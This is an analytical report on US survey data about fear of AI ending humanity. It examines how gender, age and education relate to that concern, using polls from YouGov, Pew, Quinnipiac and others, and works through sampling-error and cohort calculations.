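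All three list questions fit this account. Women were not meaningfully more likely than men to name AI in the United States in 2023 or 2025, or in Britain in 2024. But ranking can't explain why the researchers also found no notable gender difference when they asked Americans how likely AI was to cause extinction, without listing other threats.

For that question, a better explanation may be that two differences between men and women cancel out. Someone who pictures extinction as the work of a superhuman AI has to judge both whether such an AI will exist and whether it would kill everyone:

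$$P(\text{extinction}) = P(\text{superhuman AI}) \times P(\text{extinction if superhuman AI exists}).$$

Rethink Priorities found that women were more sceptical than men that AI would become more intelligent than people. Women could therefore consider superhuman AI more dangerous than men do and still give the same estimate of extinction risk. In a hypothetical example, men see a 70% chance of superhuman AI and a 20% chance that it would end humanity, while women put those chances at 56% and 25%. Both groups would then estimate a 14% chance of extinction from superhuman AI.

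No survey described here asked people for the second probability, so this remains a hypothesis. It also assumes that people are thinking of superhuman AI, and many may not be. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University Poll, 52% of Americans were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so. Someone who imagines terrorists using AI to design a virus doesn't have to believe that AI will become smarter than humanity.

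Women could also worry more than men about extinction without thinking it more likely. Rethink Priorities pointed out that when YouGov asked how concerned people were about AI ending the human race, respondents might have been reporting how likely they thought it was, how bad it would be, or how anxious they felt. Such a question could therefore show a gap that a question about probability would not.

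"Not sure" answers could hide a gender gap in concern about extinction. In YouGov's spring 2026 poll, women answered "not sure" more often than men on all eight questions about AI's effects and their trust in it, by one to eight points. On extinction concern, 18% of all respondents were unsure, more than twice the share who were unsure about AI's effects on society. If women were more often unsure about extinction too, a crosstab with equal shares of concerned men and women would mean that, among people with an opinion, women were more likely to be concerned.

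### How much could sampling error hide?

Ordinary polls survey too few people to reliably detect a modest gender gap in concern about extinction, such as five points. YouGov's spring 2026 poll of 533 men and 566 women has a margin of error of about 7.6 points on that gap, given the weights it used. Cutting the margin to three points would take about 7,000 respondents.

It is also harder to show that a gap shrinks from one question to another than to show that it exists, because both gaps have their own sampling error. In August 2025, YouGov found an eight-point gender gap in negative feelings about AI and a one-point gap in naming it as a likely cause of extinction. The margins are about 7.5 and 5.7 points. If the errors are independent, the margin on the difference between the two gaps is

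$$\sqrt{7.5^2 + 5.7^2} \approx 9.4.$$

The gender gap in negative feelings is only seven points larger than the gap on extinction, so the poll does not establish that the gap shrinks when the question turns to extinction. The result is clearer for positive feelings, where the gap was 18 points. That is 17 points larger than the extinction gap, with a margin of error of about 8.8 points. The margins for these differences are approximate because the same people answered all three questions.

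Clearer Thinking's study of 403 Americans doesn't settle the question either. It reported no correlation above 0.15 between being a woman and concern about superintelligence, but a correlation just below that threshold corresponds to a gap of about 0.3 standard deviations. Women were more concerned than men about AI overall by roughly 0.27 standard deviations, so a gap of the same size on superintelligence could have gone unreported.

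But sampling error can't explain everything. The 2023 American survey had more than twice as many respondents as a typical YouGov poll, enough to reveal gender differences on most of its topics. It would also have revealed a gap in the perceived likelihood of extinction as wide as the 14-point gap in general concern that Quinnipiac found in 2026.

Ranking is therefore the best explanation for why men and women give nearly equal answers on lists of threats, and women's doubts about superhuman AI are the most promising explanation for the results of the direct question about likelihood. If both are right, the gap should be small when people estimate the probability of extinction and larger when they say how much it worries them. Belief in superhuman AI was the weakest of the three predictors of worry in the 2023 survey, so women's doubts about it should reduce their worry less than their probability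 estimates. A poll could test this by asking the same few thousand people both questions, without listing other threats.

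## Are younger or older people more afraid that AI will end humanity?

Younger Americans appear to be more afraid than older Americans that AI will end humanity. In the clearest figures, from April 2023, 60% of adults under 30 were concerned that AI would end the human race, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. Older Americans were warier than younger ones about AI in daily life that year, but that gap has since almost disappeared, so the gap in fear of extinction may not last either.

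### YouGov's two polls of April 2023

In a YouGov (2023) poll of 20,810 US adults on 3 April 2023, older people were less concerned than younger people about the possibility that AI would cause the end of the human race on Earth. Overall, 19% were very concerned, 27% somewhat concerned, 23% not very concerned and 17% not at all concerned, while 13% were not sure.

Two earlier questions may have influenced those answers. Respondents had just said how likely they thought AI was to overtake human intelligence. They had also read that more than 1,000 technology leaders wanted a six-month pause in some AI development because of "profound risks to society and humanity".

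After comments on social media and in the press, YouGov changed the question order for a second poll of 1,000 US adult citizens, which ran from 7 to 11 April. It dropped the question about human intelligence and moved the question about a pause to after those about extinction. Respondents first said how likely humanity was to end within 10, 100, 1,000 and one million years, and how concerned they were about that. YouGov then named possible causes for the first time, asking about AI and eight other threats. The total share concerned about AI hardly changed, with 18% very concerned and 28% somewhat concerned.

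The published age comparisons come from this second poll:

| Answer | Under 30 | 65 and over | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned about AI ending humanity | 60% | 30% | 30 points |
| Concerned about human extinction from any cause | 62% | 29% | 33 points |
| Thought humanity at least somewhat likely to end within ten years | 30% | 13% | 17 points |

Neither sampling error nor "not sure" answers can explain the age gap on AI. Even with only 150 people in each age group, and weights as uneven as those in YouGov's August 2025 poll, the gap's margin of error would be about 14 points. If a quarter of the older group and none of the younger group had been unsure, concern among people with an opinion would still have been 60% in the younger group and 40% in the older.

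Young people were more worried than older people by just as wide a margin when YouGov mentioned no cause, so their greater concern was not specific to AI. The gap was also about as wide for climate change, asteroid impact, alien invasion, an act of God and a global inability to have children. But concern about nuclear weapons and world war did not vary by age.

Overall, 66% of Americans were concerned about nuclear weapons ending humanity, so the share among people aged 65 and over must have been close to that. Yet only 29% of this older group had said they were concerned when asked the general question about humanity ending from any cause. Naming nuclear weapons more than doubled concern among older people but barely changed it among the young. Naming AI had no such effect on older people. Many older Americans evidently were not thinking of nuclear war when they answered the general question,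 so it is a poor measure of how much they fear extinction.

### Has the age gap held since 2023?

YouGov has repeated its question about AI and the end of the human race several times. YouGov (2023) found slightly less concern in November than in April of that year. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI* reports a clear dip a year later. By spring 2026, concern had returned to about its initial level.

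| YouGov poll | US sample | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 | 46% |
| 7–11 April 2023 | 1,000 | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 | 43% |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 1,110 | 36% |
| 31 March–2 April 2026 | 1,099 | 45% |

Concern therefore did not rise steadily between 2023 and early 2026.

These totals can't show whether the young are still twice as concerned as the old, because a total of 45% is compatible with both the 2023 pattern and equal concern at every age. The best later comparison by age is from August 2025, when 21% of adults under 30 and 11% of those aged 65 and over picked AI from YouGov's list of possible causes of extinction. That is close to the two-to-one ratio of 2023, but the gap was only just distinguishable from zero. The age gap probably lasted until 2025, but this poll can't show whether it had widened or narrowed.

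The evidence for 2026 is less direct. Politics could not have produced the age gap in 2023, because liberals and conservatives were about equally concerned about AI ending humanity. By September 2026, YouGov had found that concern had risen among liberals, so politics could have contributed to the gap by then. If young people are more likely than old people to be liberal, this rise should have widened the gap by a few points. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that 33% of Americans saw a high risk of extinction in an October 2026 poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and the research company Ipsos, including 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans. The article describes age differences only on other questions, such as whether AI is bad for society.

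### Where the old are warier, or used to be

The age pattern in general AI attitude was almost the reverse of the pattern on extinction in 2023, and it has changed a great deal since. These are the shares of US adults who told Pew Research Center that the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited:

| Year | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over | Oldest minus youngest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
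| 2021 | 31% | 34% | 41% | 43% | 12 points |
| 2022 | 29% | 34% | 43% | 45% | 16 points |
| 2023 | 42% | 48% | 59% | 61% | 19 points |
| 2024 | 39% | 47% | 56% | 59% | 20 points |
| 2025 | 47% | 48% | 52% | 56% | 9 points |
| 2026 | 55% | 51% | 47% | 59% | 4 points |

In 2023, people aged 65 and over were 19 percentage points more likely than the under-30s to be more concerned than excited about AI, but 30 points less likely to be concerned that it would end humanity. Both can be true partly because Pew's question measures concern relative to excitement. In 2021, a quarter of the under-30s were more excited than concerned, compared with 11% of the oldest group. By 2026, the under-30s' share had also fallen to 11%, and most of the age gap in concern had disappeared.

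On some other questions, young people are now clearly more negative than older people. In June and July 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked US adults what impact AI would have on the country over the next ten years. A negative impact was expected by 47% of those aged 18 to 29 and 30% of those aged 65 and over. The margin of error on that 17-point gap is about 11 points. In the October poll reported by The Pulse of NH, 65% of Americans under 30 and 53% of those aged 40 and over called AI bad for society.

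Other research found hardly any difference by age. In the Quinnipiac University Poll of March 2026, 78% to 82% of each generation from Gen Z to the baby boomers was very or somewhat concerned about AI. Only the Silent Generation, born from 1928 to 1945, was lower, at 72%. Age also had no clear effect in Travis M.'s regression.

Young Americans are more hopeful than older ones about AI's economic benefits but also more worried about its effect on jobs, so "pessimistic" alone describes them poorly. In a May 2026 YouGov poll for *The Economist*, 45% of adults under 30 thought AI was somewhat or very likely to create economic gains that benefit everyone, compared with less than a third of those aged 45 and over. But 60% of the under-30s were somewhat or very worried that AI would replace jobs they and their families depend on, compared with 51% of all adults. The under-30s were also more optimistic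 than 45- to 64-year-olds about AI's long-term effects on society (33% against 19%), although pessimists outnumbered optimists in every age group.

Quinnipiac found an even steeper age difference when it asked about the number of jobs. Gen Z was the most pessimistic generation, with 81% expecting AI to reduce job opportunities, compared with 71% of millennials, 67% of Generation X, 66% of baby boomers and 57% of the Silent Generation. Pew Research Center asked a similar question about the next 20 years in June 2026 and found a smaller age difference. Adults under 30 (73%) were no more likely to expect fewer jobs than people aged 30 to 49 (74%) or 50 to 64 (72%), and only the oldest group was clearly less pessimistic (63%). Among adults under 30, the share expecting fewer jobs had risen from 61% in 2024.

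In Rethink Priorities' 2023 survey, the oldest Americans were the most supportive of a pause on some AI research, although they were the least inclined to consider extinction from AI at all likely. In 2026, 79% of people aged 65 and over told YouGov that AI was moving too fast, compared with 64% of adults under 30. Older people may favour slowing down because they expect to gain little from AI, but none of these surveys tested that explanation.

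The age pattern differs by policy. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's summer survey, 74% of the youngest group and 70% of the oldest said the government had done too little to regulate AI, a difference well within sampling error. The youngest group was more opposed to new data centres in their area (70%, compared with 57% of the oldest). Quinnipiac found a larger gap on military use. In its poll, 69% of Gen Z opposed letting the military use AI to select targets, while the Silent Generation leaned in favour, by 47% to 32%.

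### Why might the young fear extinction more?

One possible reason is that the young have more years of life to lose. They also have more years in which a catastrophe could reach them. If the chance of extinction is the same small number $h$ every year, a person with $L$ years left to live faces a chance of

$$1-(1-h)^L$$

of being alive when it happens. With an invented risk of 0.2% a year, that comes to about 10% for a 25-year-old with 55 years left and 3% for a 70-year-old with 15 years left.

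Expecting to live longer could make the young more concerned about extinction, but it can't explain why they also think it is more likely. A 25-year-old and a 70-year-old who agree about the danger should give the same answer about the next ten years, however long each expects to live. In April 2023, younger and older people gave different answers, and Rethink Priorities found an age difference on AI in particular that month. The lack of an age gap for nuclear weapons is also a problem for this explanation, since the young would lose more years to nuclear war too. One possible reply is that people see nuclear war as a danger today and AI as a danger decades away, when the old expect to be dead. That would also explain an age gap for climate change, but not one for asteroids, which could hit at any time.

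Younger adults may instead be more inclined to believe that humanity will end soon, whatever the cause. YouGov gave this as part of the explanation, noting that 30% of adults under 30 thought humanity was likely to end within a decade, compared with 13% of those aged 65 and over. The gap narrowed over longer periods, so the groups disagreed more about how soon humanity might end than about whether it would end in the distant future.

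The mediation formula $a \times b$ gives a rough upper limit on how much of the age gap in concern this belief explains. Here $a$ is the difference between the age groups in holding the belief, which was 17 points, or 0.17, and $b$ is the difference in concern between people of the same age who do and don't hold it. Since $b$ can't exceed 100 points, the belief can account for at most 17 of the 33 points in concern about extinction from any cause. If $b$ were 50 points, which is still a strong link, the belief would account for about nine. The calculation treats the belief as all or nothing and assumes that $b$ is the same at every age, but the result is consistent with YouGov's observation that the age gap was larger for concern than for likelihood.

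Older Americans also have a more specific reason to dismiss the danger from AI. Rethink Priorities found them more sceptical than younger adults, "by a substantial margin", that AI would become more intelligent than people. The same doubt may also lower women's estimates of extinction risk. This scepticism may well be the best explanation of the age gap on AI, but it does not explain the equally wide age gaps on asteroids and alien invasion.

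Generational experience might explain why the age groups differ on some threats but not others. Everyone aged 65 or over in April 2023 was born by 1958 and grew up during the Cold War, when nuclear war was a familiar fear. If young people are generally more worried about extinction, those memories could have raised older people's concern about nuclear weapons and world war to the same level. This explanation fits the two exceptions, but nobody predicted them, and YouGov did not ask people about their memories.

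Experience with AI is a weaker explanation for the 2023 gap. According to Axios' *Youth poll* (2026), 27% of Americans aged 18 to 34 believe that they or someone they know has lost a job because an employer replaced them with AI. Research suggests that the real share is smaller, but the belief could still make young people more hostile to AI. It can't have done much to create the gap in fear of extinction, which already existed in April 2023, when ChatGPT had been available for little more than four months.

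### Age, generation or the moment?

How the age gap changes will depend on its cause. If people fear extinction more because they are young, their fear should fade as they grow older. If they fear it more because of when they were born, they will stay afraid as they age, and overall concern will rise as they replace older generations. If the news of spring 2023 affected the young more than the old, the gap could disappear within a few years.

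Researchers call these age, cohort and period effects, a cohort being the people born in the same years. A single poll can't separate age from cohort, because

$$\text{age} = \text{year of survey} - \text{year of birth}.$$

Everyone in a poll is surveyed in the same year, so each age corresponds to one birth year, and the poll can't separate the effect of age from that of birth year. All of YouGov's respondents under 30 were born after April 1993, and no statistical method could compare them with people born in the 1950s at the same age. A larger sample doesn't remove this ambiguity, which is the same in the first poll, with 20,810 respondents, as in the second, with 1,000. Sorting people by generation, as Quinnipiac does, doesn't remove it either, because its Gen Z respondents, born from 1997 to 2008, are almost the same group as Pew's adults under 30.

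Repeated surveys help, but only partly. Suppose worry changes by $\alpha$ points for each year of age, $\beta$ for each later year of birth and $\gamma$ for each calendar year. Three kinds of comparison are then possible:

| Comparison | What stays fixed | Yearly difference |
|---|---|---|
| Older and younger people in one survey | Survey year | $\alpha-\beta$ |
| The same cohort in successive surveys | Birth year | $\alpha+\gamma$ |
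| The same age group in successive surveys | Age | $\beta+\gamma$ |

Every comparison mixes two effects. Adding any number to both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ and subtracting it from $\gamma$ leaves the results of all three comparisons unchanged, so even perfect data from a hundred yearly surveys could not determine the three effects. In April 2023, concern about AI ending humanity was roughly 0.6 points lower for each additional year of age, if the two age groups were about 50 years apart on average. That could reflect an age effect of −0.6 with no cohort effect, a cohort effect of +0.6 with no age effect, or any other pair in which the age effect minus the cohort effect is −0.6.

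Sudden changes are easier to interpret, because people age and generations replace each other slowly. Between 2022 and 2023, the share of people who told Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI rose by 13 to 16 points in every age group. Events must have caused most of this rise, since everyone had aged only one year and only about one in twelve of the under-30s had turned 30.

Many young Americans must also have changed their minds since then, because the shift was too fast for generational replacement to explain. From 2023 to 2026, the share of under-30s who were more concerned than excited rose from 42% to 55%. About a quarter of that age group turned 30 in those three years, and younger people took their place. If those who stayed had not changed their minds, and those who left had been typical of the group, about 94% of the newcomers would have had to be more concerned than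 excited to produce the increase. Ageing can't explain it either, since the share in 2023 was only six points higher among people aged 30 to 49 than among under-30s.

Interviewing the same people again measures such changes directly. The Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed 1,241 US adults in early 2026 and again that summer. The share who expected AI to have a negative impact on the country fell by only 1.4 points, which is within the margin of error, but the correlation between people's first and second answers was just 0.64. Some of that instability is random variation in how people answer, and some is people changing their minds in opposite directions, which cancels out in the total.

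A similar panel on extinction would have to run for decades to show whether young people stay afraid as they age. The Pew figures suggest it might become clear sooner whether the age gap is temporary. In 2024, older Americans were 20 points more likely than younger ones to be mainly concerned about AI, and two years later the difference was four points.

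## Do people with more education fear advanced AI less?

Recent American polls don't show that people with more education fear advanced AI less. People with and without degrees report about the same concern about AI in general, and the small differences between them on losing control of AI and on extinction could easily be sampling error. The clear education gaps are on policy, where graduates are more likely to support specific safety rules and less likely to choose a ban on more powerful AI when regulation is the alternative.

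### General attitudes

The AI Policy Institute's *AI Crosstabs* (2026) covers 1,007 US likely voters polled online on 10 and 11 June 2026. The institute is a think tank that campaigns for AI regulation. The crosstabs divide respondents into "college" (320 people with a bachelor's degree or more) and "no college" (687). Most of the "no college" group (57%) had an associate's degree or had attended college without getting a degree.

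The institute asked whether people were more excited about growth in AI or more concerned about the risks.

| Answer | College | No college |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly excited | 3% | 6% |
| Somewhat excited | 19% | 10% |
| Totally neutral | 18% | 20% |
| Somewhat concerned | 27% | 19% |
| Mostly concerned | 30% | 36% |
| Not sure | 3% | 8% |

In total, 57% of graduates and 55% of non-graduates were concerned. The published margin of error of ±4.2 points for the whole sample implies a design effect of about 1.85, so the two-point gap has a margin of error of about nine points. The share of graduates who are concerned could be as much as 11 points higher than the share of non-graduates, or seven points lower.

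In the same table, which group looks warier depends on which answers count as concern. Non-graduates were six points more likely to be "mostly concerned", but graduates were two points more likely to be either "mostly" or "somewhat concerned". Graduates were also more often excited (22% against 16%), because fewer of them were neutral or unsure.

A poll with finer education categories suggests that any divide is between people who stopped at high school and everyone else. From 30 April to 4 May 2025, Rasmussen Reports and the Heartland Institute (2025) asked 1,067 US likely voters how concerned they were about AI. Heartland, a free-market think tank, sponsored the poll, and the question opened with a statement that AI was becoming much more important to the economy and society. A later question asked whether AI would be used more to empower individuals or to control them over the next decade.

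| Highest education | Respondents | Very concerned | Very or somewhat concerned | Expect AI to control people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High school | 214 | 33% | 65% | 41% |
| Some college | 269 | 31% | 75% | 48% |
| College degree | 395 | 31% | 76% | 42% |
| Graduate degree | 155 | 32% | 74% | 35% |

Strong concern hardly varied with education. Total concern was 11 points lower among people with only a high school diploma than among those with a college degree, the opposite of what we would expect if education reduced fear. If the poll's weights were as uneven as YouGov's, the margin of error on that gap is about ten points, so the gap is only just distinguishable from zero. Grouping these respondents the way the AI Policy Institute does would shrink it to about six points. On the question about control, people with some college were the most pessimistic and those with graduate degrees the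 least, so neither concern nor pessimism about control rose or fell steadily with education.

Education had no notable effect in Clearer Thinking's regression on 403 Americans either. In other countries the less educated are sometimes more worried, as Pew found in about half of the 25 countries it surveyed in 2025.

### Losing control and extinction

The AI Policy Institute also found that 86% of graduates and 82% of non-graduates agreed with a statement that there is "a serious risk of losing control" of AI systems as they become more powerful, and that Congress should ensure this risk is addressed. 85% of graduates and 81% of non-graduates agreed that companies should not build AI systems smarter than humans until they can show that they can control them.

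Both gaps are four points, with margins of error between six and seven points, so neither is distinguishable from zero. Part of each gap also comes from non-graduates being unsure more often. Among people with an opinion, 92% of graduates and 93% of non-graduates agreed with the first statement, and 93% of graduates and 91% of non-graduates agreed with the second.

The wording probably raised agreement in both groups. The first statement combines a claim about danger with a demand on Congress, so someone could agree mainly because of one of them. Neither statement came with a counterargument, although most of the poll's policy questions did, according to the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). More than 80% of both groups agreed, which also left little room for an education gap.

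In a Fox News poll of 1,004 US registered voters conducted from 28 February to 2 March 2026, 52% were extremely or very concerned that AI would eventually take control of humans. Very conservative voters (63%) and voters with household incomes below $50,000 (59%) were among the most concerned groups. Fox News did not mention any difference by education on this question in its article.

In YouGov's spring 2026 poll, non-graduates were three points more likely than graduates to be concerned about extinction, but they were also more often unsure. If everyone who was unsure had to choose, the concerned share could be anywhere from 46% to 68% among non-graduates and from 43% to 53% among graduates. The graduates' share could therefore be anywhere from 25 points lower to seven points higher than the non-graduates', even before accounting for sampling error.

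In another poll, from October 2025, Yahoo/YouGov (2025) asked 1,770 US adults how likely it was that "AI will destroy humanity", with no "not sure" option. A fifth said very likely and 34% somewhat likely, or 53% in total after rounding. According to second-hand accounts, more educated respondents were slightly less alarmed. But if about a third of the sample had degrees, the margin of error on an education gap would be between six and seven points, too large to distinguish a slight gap from none.

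Forcing people to answer also leads some to answer without much thought. In the same list of predictions, 61% thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, and 63% thought it likely that AI would become so advanced that humans couldn't control it, so at least 24% called both likely. Some of them may have agreed with each statement without weighing it, a habit that survey researchers often find more common among people with less education. That habit alone could make non-graduates look slightly more afraid of extinction.

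### Policy

The education gaps are much larger on some of the AI Policy Institute's policy questions.

| Position | College | No college | Gap | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support a bill requiring safety tests before release | 80% | 66% | 14 points | ±7.7 |
| Support protection for whistleblowers at AI companies | 78% | 64% | 14 points | ±7.9 |
| Support safety standards shared with other countries | 64% | 49% | 15 points | ±8.8 |
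| Support a formal safety review of advanced models | 68% | 63% | 5 points | ±8.5 |
| Prefer a ban to regulatory guardrails | 13% | 25% | −12 points | ±6.7 |
| Prefer a ban to no regulation | 63% | 63% | 0 points | ±8.7 |

"Not sure" answers explain only some of this. Among people with an opinion, 90% of graduates and 81% of non-graduates supported the safety-testing bill, a smaller gap than in the table. The gap on international standards stayed at about 15 points.

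Two questions asked about a temporary ban on building AI systems more powerful than today's until research shows that they would be safe. Graduates and non-graduates were equally likely to choose the ban when the alternative was no regulation. Support for the ban was lower when the alternative was mandatory safety measures, by 50 points among graduates and 38 points among non-graduates, so only this second question showed an education gap.

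Graduates therefore seem to have more faith in regulation as a remedy, which is different from how afraid they are. The poll didn't test why, but graduates may trust government agencies more or find a detailed proposal easier to judge.

The Rasmussen and Heartland poll found a similar gap in support for a law requiring developers to design AI that protects constitutional rights. Among people with graduate degrees, 65% strongly supported it, compared with 47% of those with a college degree and 45% of those with only a high school diploma.

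Broader questions seem to divide people less by education. In May 2026, 80% of registered voters told Fox News that regulation should put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation. Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026) describes differences by age and party but none by education. Fox News' *Too Fast, Too Unchecked?* (2026) covers a January poll in which six in ten thought the use of AI was moving too fast. It describes differences by gender, race, age and party, but also none by education. Both articles might have left out a modest education gap.

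### Women without degrees

Education might matter more for one gender than for the other (a statistical interaction), and there is a hint of this in Fox News polls. In April 2026, Fox News (2026) asked 1,001 US registered voters whether they had a generally favourable or unfavourable opinion of "artificial intelligence technology". Overall, 43% were favourable and 54% unfavourable. *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026) reported that 60% of women without a college degree were unfavourable, making them one of the most negative groups. In the network's poll a few weeks earlier, 63% of women in this group said AI was not useful in their daily lives, compared with 53% of all voters.

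These figures don't establish an interaction, because that takes four numbers and Fox News highlighted only one of them. The interaction is the education gap among women minus the education gap among men. Here are three invented sets of unfavourable shares that all fit the published results if the four groups are equally large:

| Group | Gender gap only | Both gaps, no interaction | Interaction |
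|---|---|---|---|
| Women without a degree | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Women with a degree | 60% | 56% | 52% |
| Men without a degree | 48% | 52% | 52% |
| Men with a degree | 48% | 48% | 52% |

In the first set, education makes no difference to anyone. In the last, it matters only among women.

Even all four numbers would rarely settle the question in a poll of this size. For its September 2026 poll of 1,211 registered voters, Fox News (2026) gave margins of ±8 points for white women with a degree, ±5.5 for white women without one, ±7 for white men with a degree and ±6.5 for white men without one. The margin on the interaction among white voters is then

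$$\sqrt{8^2+5.5^2+7^2+6.5^2}\approx 13.6 \text{ points}.$$

Such a poll could reliably detect a difference only if education shifted white women's opinions by about 14 points more than white men's. The AI Policy Institute's crosstabs don't show whether this difference exists, because they list gender and education in separate columns.

### Why is the pattern mixed?

Graduates differ from non-graduates in income, politics, use of AI and type of job, and some of these differences can make them more worried about advanced AI while others make them less worried.

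People with higher incomes tend to have a better opinion of AI. In the April Fox News poll, 54% of voters in households earning $100,000 or more had a favourable view, 11 points above the average. Newsmax's *Voters Uneasy on AI, Distrust Both Parties* (2026) describes an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters from around the start of March, in which upper-class voters were one of the two most favourable groups. Positive views led by two points among them, while negative views led by 20 points among all voters. In the Rasmussen and Heartland poll, 35% of people with family incomes below $50,000 were very concerned, compared with 24% of those with incomes of $100,000 to $200,000. Graduates tend to earn more than people with only a high school diploma but were no less likely to be very concerned, so something else about them may be offsetting the effect of income.

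Politics is one possible explanation, but its effect depends on the question. In the Rasmussen and Heartland poll, 49% of people with graduate degrees had voted for Kamala Harris, compared with 35% of those with only a high school diploma. Democrats were more negative about AI than Republicans in the April Fox News poll, so politics should make graduates warier of AI in general. But it should make them less worried about AI taking control of humans, because 58% of Republicans were concerned about that, six points more than all voters. It should also make them more worried about extinction, since YouGov found in March 2026 that 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned that "a technology", not necessarily AI, would end the human race.

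The make-up of a sample can also distort the education gap. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, men were 56% of the graduates and 43% of the non-graduates, although American women are at least as likely as men to have a degree. The institute weighted its sample by gender and by education, but that doesn't guarantee the right mix of men and women within each education group. In this poll, 47% of men and 65% of women were more concerned than excited. If education made no difference within each gender, the imbalance would have changed the education gap by

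$$(0.56-0.43)\times 47+(0.44-0.57)\times 65\approx -2.3 \text{ points}.$$

Graduates would then have been about two points less concerned than non-graduates. They were actually two points more concerned, so with equal shares of men and women the gap would have been about four points, which is still well within sampling error. The same calculation for party gives an effect of less than half a point.

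If graduates use AI more than other people do, that probably makes them look more relaxed about it. YouGov (2026) found in March that 62% of people who had seen AI used but never used it expected it to have negative effects on society, compared with 47% of all US adults. But knowledge of AI is different from use, and in a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), people who scored high on knowledge were more likely than others to see AI's risks as a good reason not to develop expert-level or superhuman systems.

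However, graduates tend to have jobs that are more exposed to AI, which may make them worry more about their work without making them fear extinction. Technical experience doesn't seem to reduce fear of extinction much. In YouGov's March survey, 43% of people who had ever worked in the technology industry were concerned that a technology would end the human race, compared with 41% of all Americans.

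## Does general sensitivity to risk explain the gender gap?

Risk aversion probably explains some of the gap, but not most of it. Women were warier than men of many technologies long before AI became a public issue. In a study of about 3,000 Americans and Canadians, the gender gap in support for workplace AI disappeared when job gains were certain. But among people in the study who avoided a gamble, women still saw more risk in AI than men did. Risk aversion also doesn't explain the survey results on extinction well.

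### The white male effect

In *Gender, Race, and Perception of Environmental Health Risks* (1994), James Flynn, Paul Slovic and C. K. Mertz compared how 1,275 white and 214 non-white Americans rated the health risks of 25 hazards, including nuclear waste, pesticides and suntanning. White women saw considerably more risk than white men, while non-white women and men gave similar ratings. White men gave consistently lower ratings than the other three groups, a pattern researchers call the white male effect.

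About 30% of white men rated the risks as extremely low, and this minority accounted for most of the effect. These men tended to be more educated, have higher incomes and be more politically conservative than other respondents, and to trust experts and institutions more.

Similarly, a minority of enthusiastic men accounted for much of the gender gap in attitudes to AI in YouGov's August 2025 poll. These men are not necessarily the same sort of men as those who were unconcerned about nuclear waste.

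The finding that non-white men and women agreed is less certain than the finding that white men and women differed. With 214 non-white respondents split evenly by gender, a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation could have gone undetected. For *Gender, Race, and Perceived Risk* (2000), Melissa Finucane and colleagues interviewed about 1,200 US adults and deliberately included more people from racial minorities. White men again tended to see the least risk, and non-white women often saw the most.

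These results count against the idea that women simply dislike risk more than men do. If all women shared that disposition, the gap should be about the same size in every racial group. Flynn and his colleagues thought that power and vulnerability mattered more. White men are more likely than other people to own, manage and profit from hazardous technologies, and they have more say over how society uses them. Women and minorities get fewer of the benefits and have less protection when something goes wrong.

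Brookings' *AI poses disproportionate risks to women* (2023) makes a similar argument about AI. It attributes women's concern mainly to fears about economic security, personal security and sweeping change, and notes that most victims of deepfakes are women. If this argument is right, the gender gap should be widest for the harms that affect women most. Pew's August 2024 survey gives little support for that, because men and women differed only slightly on most specific harms, including job losses and impersonation. Men and women were also equally likely to tell Pew in 2025 that they had little or no control over AI in their lives, which is hard to reconcile with an explanation based on power.

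Dan Kahan and colleagues proposed a different explanation in *Culture and Identity-Protective Cognition* (2007). People belong to groups whose standing depends on certain activities, such as running industries or owning guns. A claim that one of these activities is dangerous threatens the group's status, so its members find reasons to dismiss the claim. Kahan's team tested this on about 1,800 Americans, measuring how far each person favoured social hierarchy over equality, and individual freedom over collective responsibility. White men with hierarchical and individualistic views were especially sceptical about the dangers of guns and pollution, and they accounted for much of the white male effect.

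On this account, men who identify with business and free markets should play down the dangers of AI. Earlier evidence does not fit this. *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence*, a 2021 study, found that more conservative people saw more risk in using AI for medical diagnoses (a standardised coefficient of 0.14) and in driverless cars (0.22). The results were similar for fiscal conservatism, which is closer to Kahan's individualism. Women still saw more risk than men in models that controlled for conservatism. But few people tied their identities to their views on AI in 2021. Since then, concern about extinction has risen among American liberals and barely moved among conservatives, so the account may fit better now.

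### A survey of Americans and Canadians

*Explaining Women's Skepticism toward Artificial Intelligence*, by Sophie Borwein, Beatrice Magistro, R. Michael Alvarez and two co-authors (*PNAS Nexus*, January 2026), is the closest test of whether risk aversion explains attitudes toward AI. Its data come from an opt-in YouGov panel in November 2023, about a year after ChatGPT's release, according to Caltech, where Alvarez works. Hedrih (2026), in *Women perceive AI as riskier than men do, study finds*, reports that there were 3,049 participants.

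According to The Brighter Side's *Women think artificial intelligence is riskier than men do, study finds*, the study's main question had participants rate from 0 to 10 how strongly they agreed that the potential risks of generative AI outweigh its benefits for themselves and their communities. Women averaged 4.87 and men 4.38. The researchers also compared men and women in a regression that controlled for age group, education and country.

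Women scored about half a point higher than men on whether AI's risks outweigh its benefits, averaging 4.87 against 4.38 on a scale from 0 to 10. Both averages were below the midpoint, so women as a group disagreed that the risks outweigh the benefits, though slightly less than men did. Some accounts overstate this gap. Ulea (2026), in *Women are more sceptical of AI than men*, writes that women were about 11% more likely than men to say the risks outweighed the benefits. But the 11% is how much higher women's average score was (4.87 / 4.38 ≈ 1.11), which doesn't show how many people held that view.

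In Northeastern Global News' *Faced with uncertainty, women are more skeptical of AI than men*, Magistro said the gap was about as large as the better-known gender gap in attitudes to international trade. Women are more protectionist than men, and earlier research identified risk as one of the reasons.

To measure risk aversion, the researchers offered participants a hypothetical choice between $1,000 for certain and a 50% chance of $2,000. Both options are worth $1,000 on average, so the researchers classified people who took the certain money as risk-averse. More women than men took the certain money, both among people with university degrees and among those without.

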